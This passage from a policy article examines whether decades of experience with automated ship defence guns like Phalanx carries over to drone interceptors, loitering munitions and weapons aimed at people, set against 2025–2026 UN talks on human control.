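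Their description fits Hawley's account of how little "positive human control" could mean for Patriot crews. It also explains how governments can support human control in principle but disagree about what it requires. In September, for example, Turkey stated on record that control and human judgement should not mean constant, direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use.

A defender of these systems could answer that automation often did not lower the standard of human control, because no higher standard was possible. A ship's crew with 17 seconds to stop a missile cannot study the evidence at length, and refusing to automate would have left them undefended. More human involvement does not guarantee better decisions. The captains of *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* had more say over their shots than a Phalanx operator has in automatic mode, and both fired at the wrong aircraft. States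 can also accept a practice for missile defence without making it the standard for every other weapon.

The 2026 talks support parts of both arguments. The December 2025 draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and calls for training, testing and measures against automation bias. Governments would have had no reason to draft these provisions if they had simply adopted the Patriot standard of 2003. But Norway set existing ship guns aside because they were uncontroversial, and mentioned no evidence of how well crews supervise them. If other governments do the same in 2027 and 2028, they will exclude the weapons with the longest history of supervision from the debate about good supervision. That would support Bode and Watts's warning about an unexamined standard.

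### How far the record carries over

The measures in the UN draft provide a practical way to test whether experience with one weapon applies to another. They include limits on the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation and the number of engagements, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time. The table compares ship defence with three other uses of autonomy on most of these conditions, as well as on clutter (the harmless objects that a weapon must ignore) and communications. The entries describe typical uses, and individual models differ.

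| Condition | Ship gun such as Phalanx | Autonomous drone interceptor | Loitering munition | Weapon aimed at people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Incoming missiles and aircraft | Attack drones | Radars, vehicles and other equipment | People |
| Clutter | Low on the open sea, high near airports and air routes | Birds, friendly drones, light aircraft | Civilian vehicles and equipment | Civilians, the wounded, people surrendering |
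| Duration | Seconds per engagement, though the mode can stay on for hours | Minutes per flight | Up to several hours | Possibly days for a sentry gun |
| Area | A few kilometres around the ship | Several kilometres or more from the launcher, often over land | Potentially hundreds of square kilometres | A fixed field of view for a sentry gun, much more for a drone |
| Communications | Crew aboard the same ship | Usually a radio link | A radio link, or none | Often a cable for a sentry gun, radio for a drone |
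| Ability to stop | Crew can stop the gun but not recall its rounds | Operator can break off while the link works | The same, or a timer | Operator can stop further shots while connected |

Drone interceptors, small aircraft that ram attack drones or explode near them, are the closest match to ship defence. The target is usually an uncrewed weapon on its way to attack, and there is little time to stop it. An interceptor's mistake may even do less harm than a ship gun's if the object wrongly targeted is another drone.

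Light aircraft and helicopters are the main complication, because they can fly at the same speed as a large attack drone. A simple calculation shows how much they matter. Suppose that an attack drone that gets through kills 0.5 people on average, and that a light aircraft carries four. A commander who wants to minimise expected deaths should fire only if

probability that the target is a drone > 4 / (4 + 0.5) = 89%

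If a detected object must be either a threat or an uncrewed friendly drone, expected deaths give no reason to hold fire. The same interceptor could therefore be acceptable in airspace closed to crewed aircraft but reckless near a hospital's helicopter route. Years of use in closed airspace would provide little evidence about its safety near that route, because the software would hardly ever have had to recognise a helicopter.

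Loitering munitions, such as the Israeli Harpy, circle over an area until they find something to attack. Like ship guns, they can aim at equipment and use fixed criteria, but they examine many more objects because they search for targets instead of responding only to objects that approach.

Suppose one flies at 100 km per hour for two hours and searches a strip 2 km wide. It covers 400 square kilometres, compared with about 43 inside the 2-nautical-mile range at which Phalanx usually opens fire. With five civilian vehicles per square kilometre, it examines 2,000 of them. If the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 10,000 for a target, and the errors are independent, then

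chance of selecting a civilian vehicle = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰ = 18%

This assumes that the munition finds no real target first. If a ship gun with the same error rate examined 20 friendly aircraft in those two hours, it would have a 0.2 per cent chance of selecting one. Its clean record would look far more impressive even though its software was no better than the munition's.

A separate problem is that information about an area goes out of date. A crew that switches on a gun during a missile attack usually has recent knowledge of nearby traffic, but a bus 30 km from a munition's search area can be inside it half an hour after launch. At the August meeting, Brazil's delegate argued that a munition that searches for hours or days raises much the same problems as full autonomy, even if someone chose its specific target beforehand, because circumstances may change before it strikes. Brazil therefore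 wanted a weapon to fall outside the UN description only if people had chosen the time and circumstances of the attack as well as the specific target.

The ICRC also worried that "group of targets" could mean a whole class, such as tanks in general. A person could then pick the class and let the weapon find its own tanks, yet the weapon would fall outside the description. Pakistan said the "paradigm case" for the talks was a munition sent against a category of objects over a wide area for an extended period. The chair's September interpretation met the ICRC's concern by keeping such weapons inside the description. It also makes the argument from long use harder to apply, because a gun that protects one ship and a munition that searches a province would share a legal category but have very little operating experience in common.

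The comparison with ship defence fails most clearly on communications. A Phalanx crew is aboard the same ship as the gun, while a drone's operators depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam. Armed forces often want autonomy so that a drone can carry on when the link fails, which means the software takes over just when human supervision is lost. The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed not to select new targets after losing contact. Turkey took a more permissive position at the August meeting, arguing that some systems must keep limited autonomy to finish a mission or defend themselves under jamming.

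Losing the link also removes the main benefit of supervision, which is stopping a run of errors. Suppose an army launches 50 loitering munitions and the first hits a civilian lorry. The operators recognise the mistake at once, but jamming has cut off about 20 of the other 49, which continue with the same faulty criteria. A timer can eventually destroy or disarm them, and the December draft would accept self-destruction or self-deactivation in place of a person's ability to switch the weapon off. A timer limits how long an error can continue, but it doesn't let operators stop the munitions when they discover the mistake.

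Weapons aimed at people differ from ship defence even where the other conditions match. A sentry gun can be wired to a nearby operator and cover a small, fixed area, much as a ship gun does. But a missile flying at a ship is a threat because of its speed and direction, which radar can measure. Whether a soldier may lawfully attack a person depends on who that person is and what they are doing, and the answer can change in a moment. A fighter who drops a rifle and raises both hands is no longer a lawful target, although their body heat and position, which sensors measure easily, may hardly have changed.

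Neither version of the Pentagon's exemption covers weapons that select people as targets. At the August meeting, Sri Lanka and the Holy See wanted an explicit ban on such weapons. The history of ship guns cannot settle whether a ban is right, because those guns target missiles and their software has never had to recognise a person surrendering. Sentry guns would provide more relevant evidence, but there is no published record of the Super aEgis II sentry gun's automatic mode in service.
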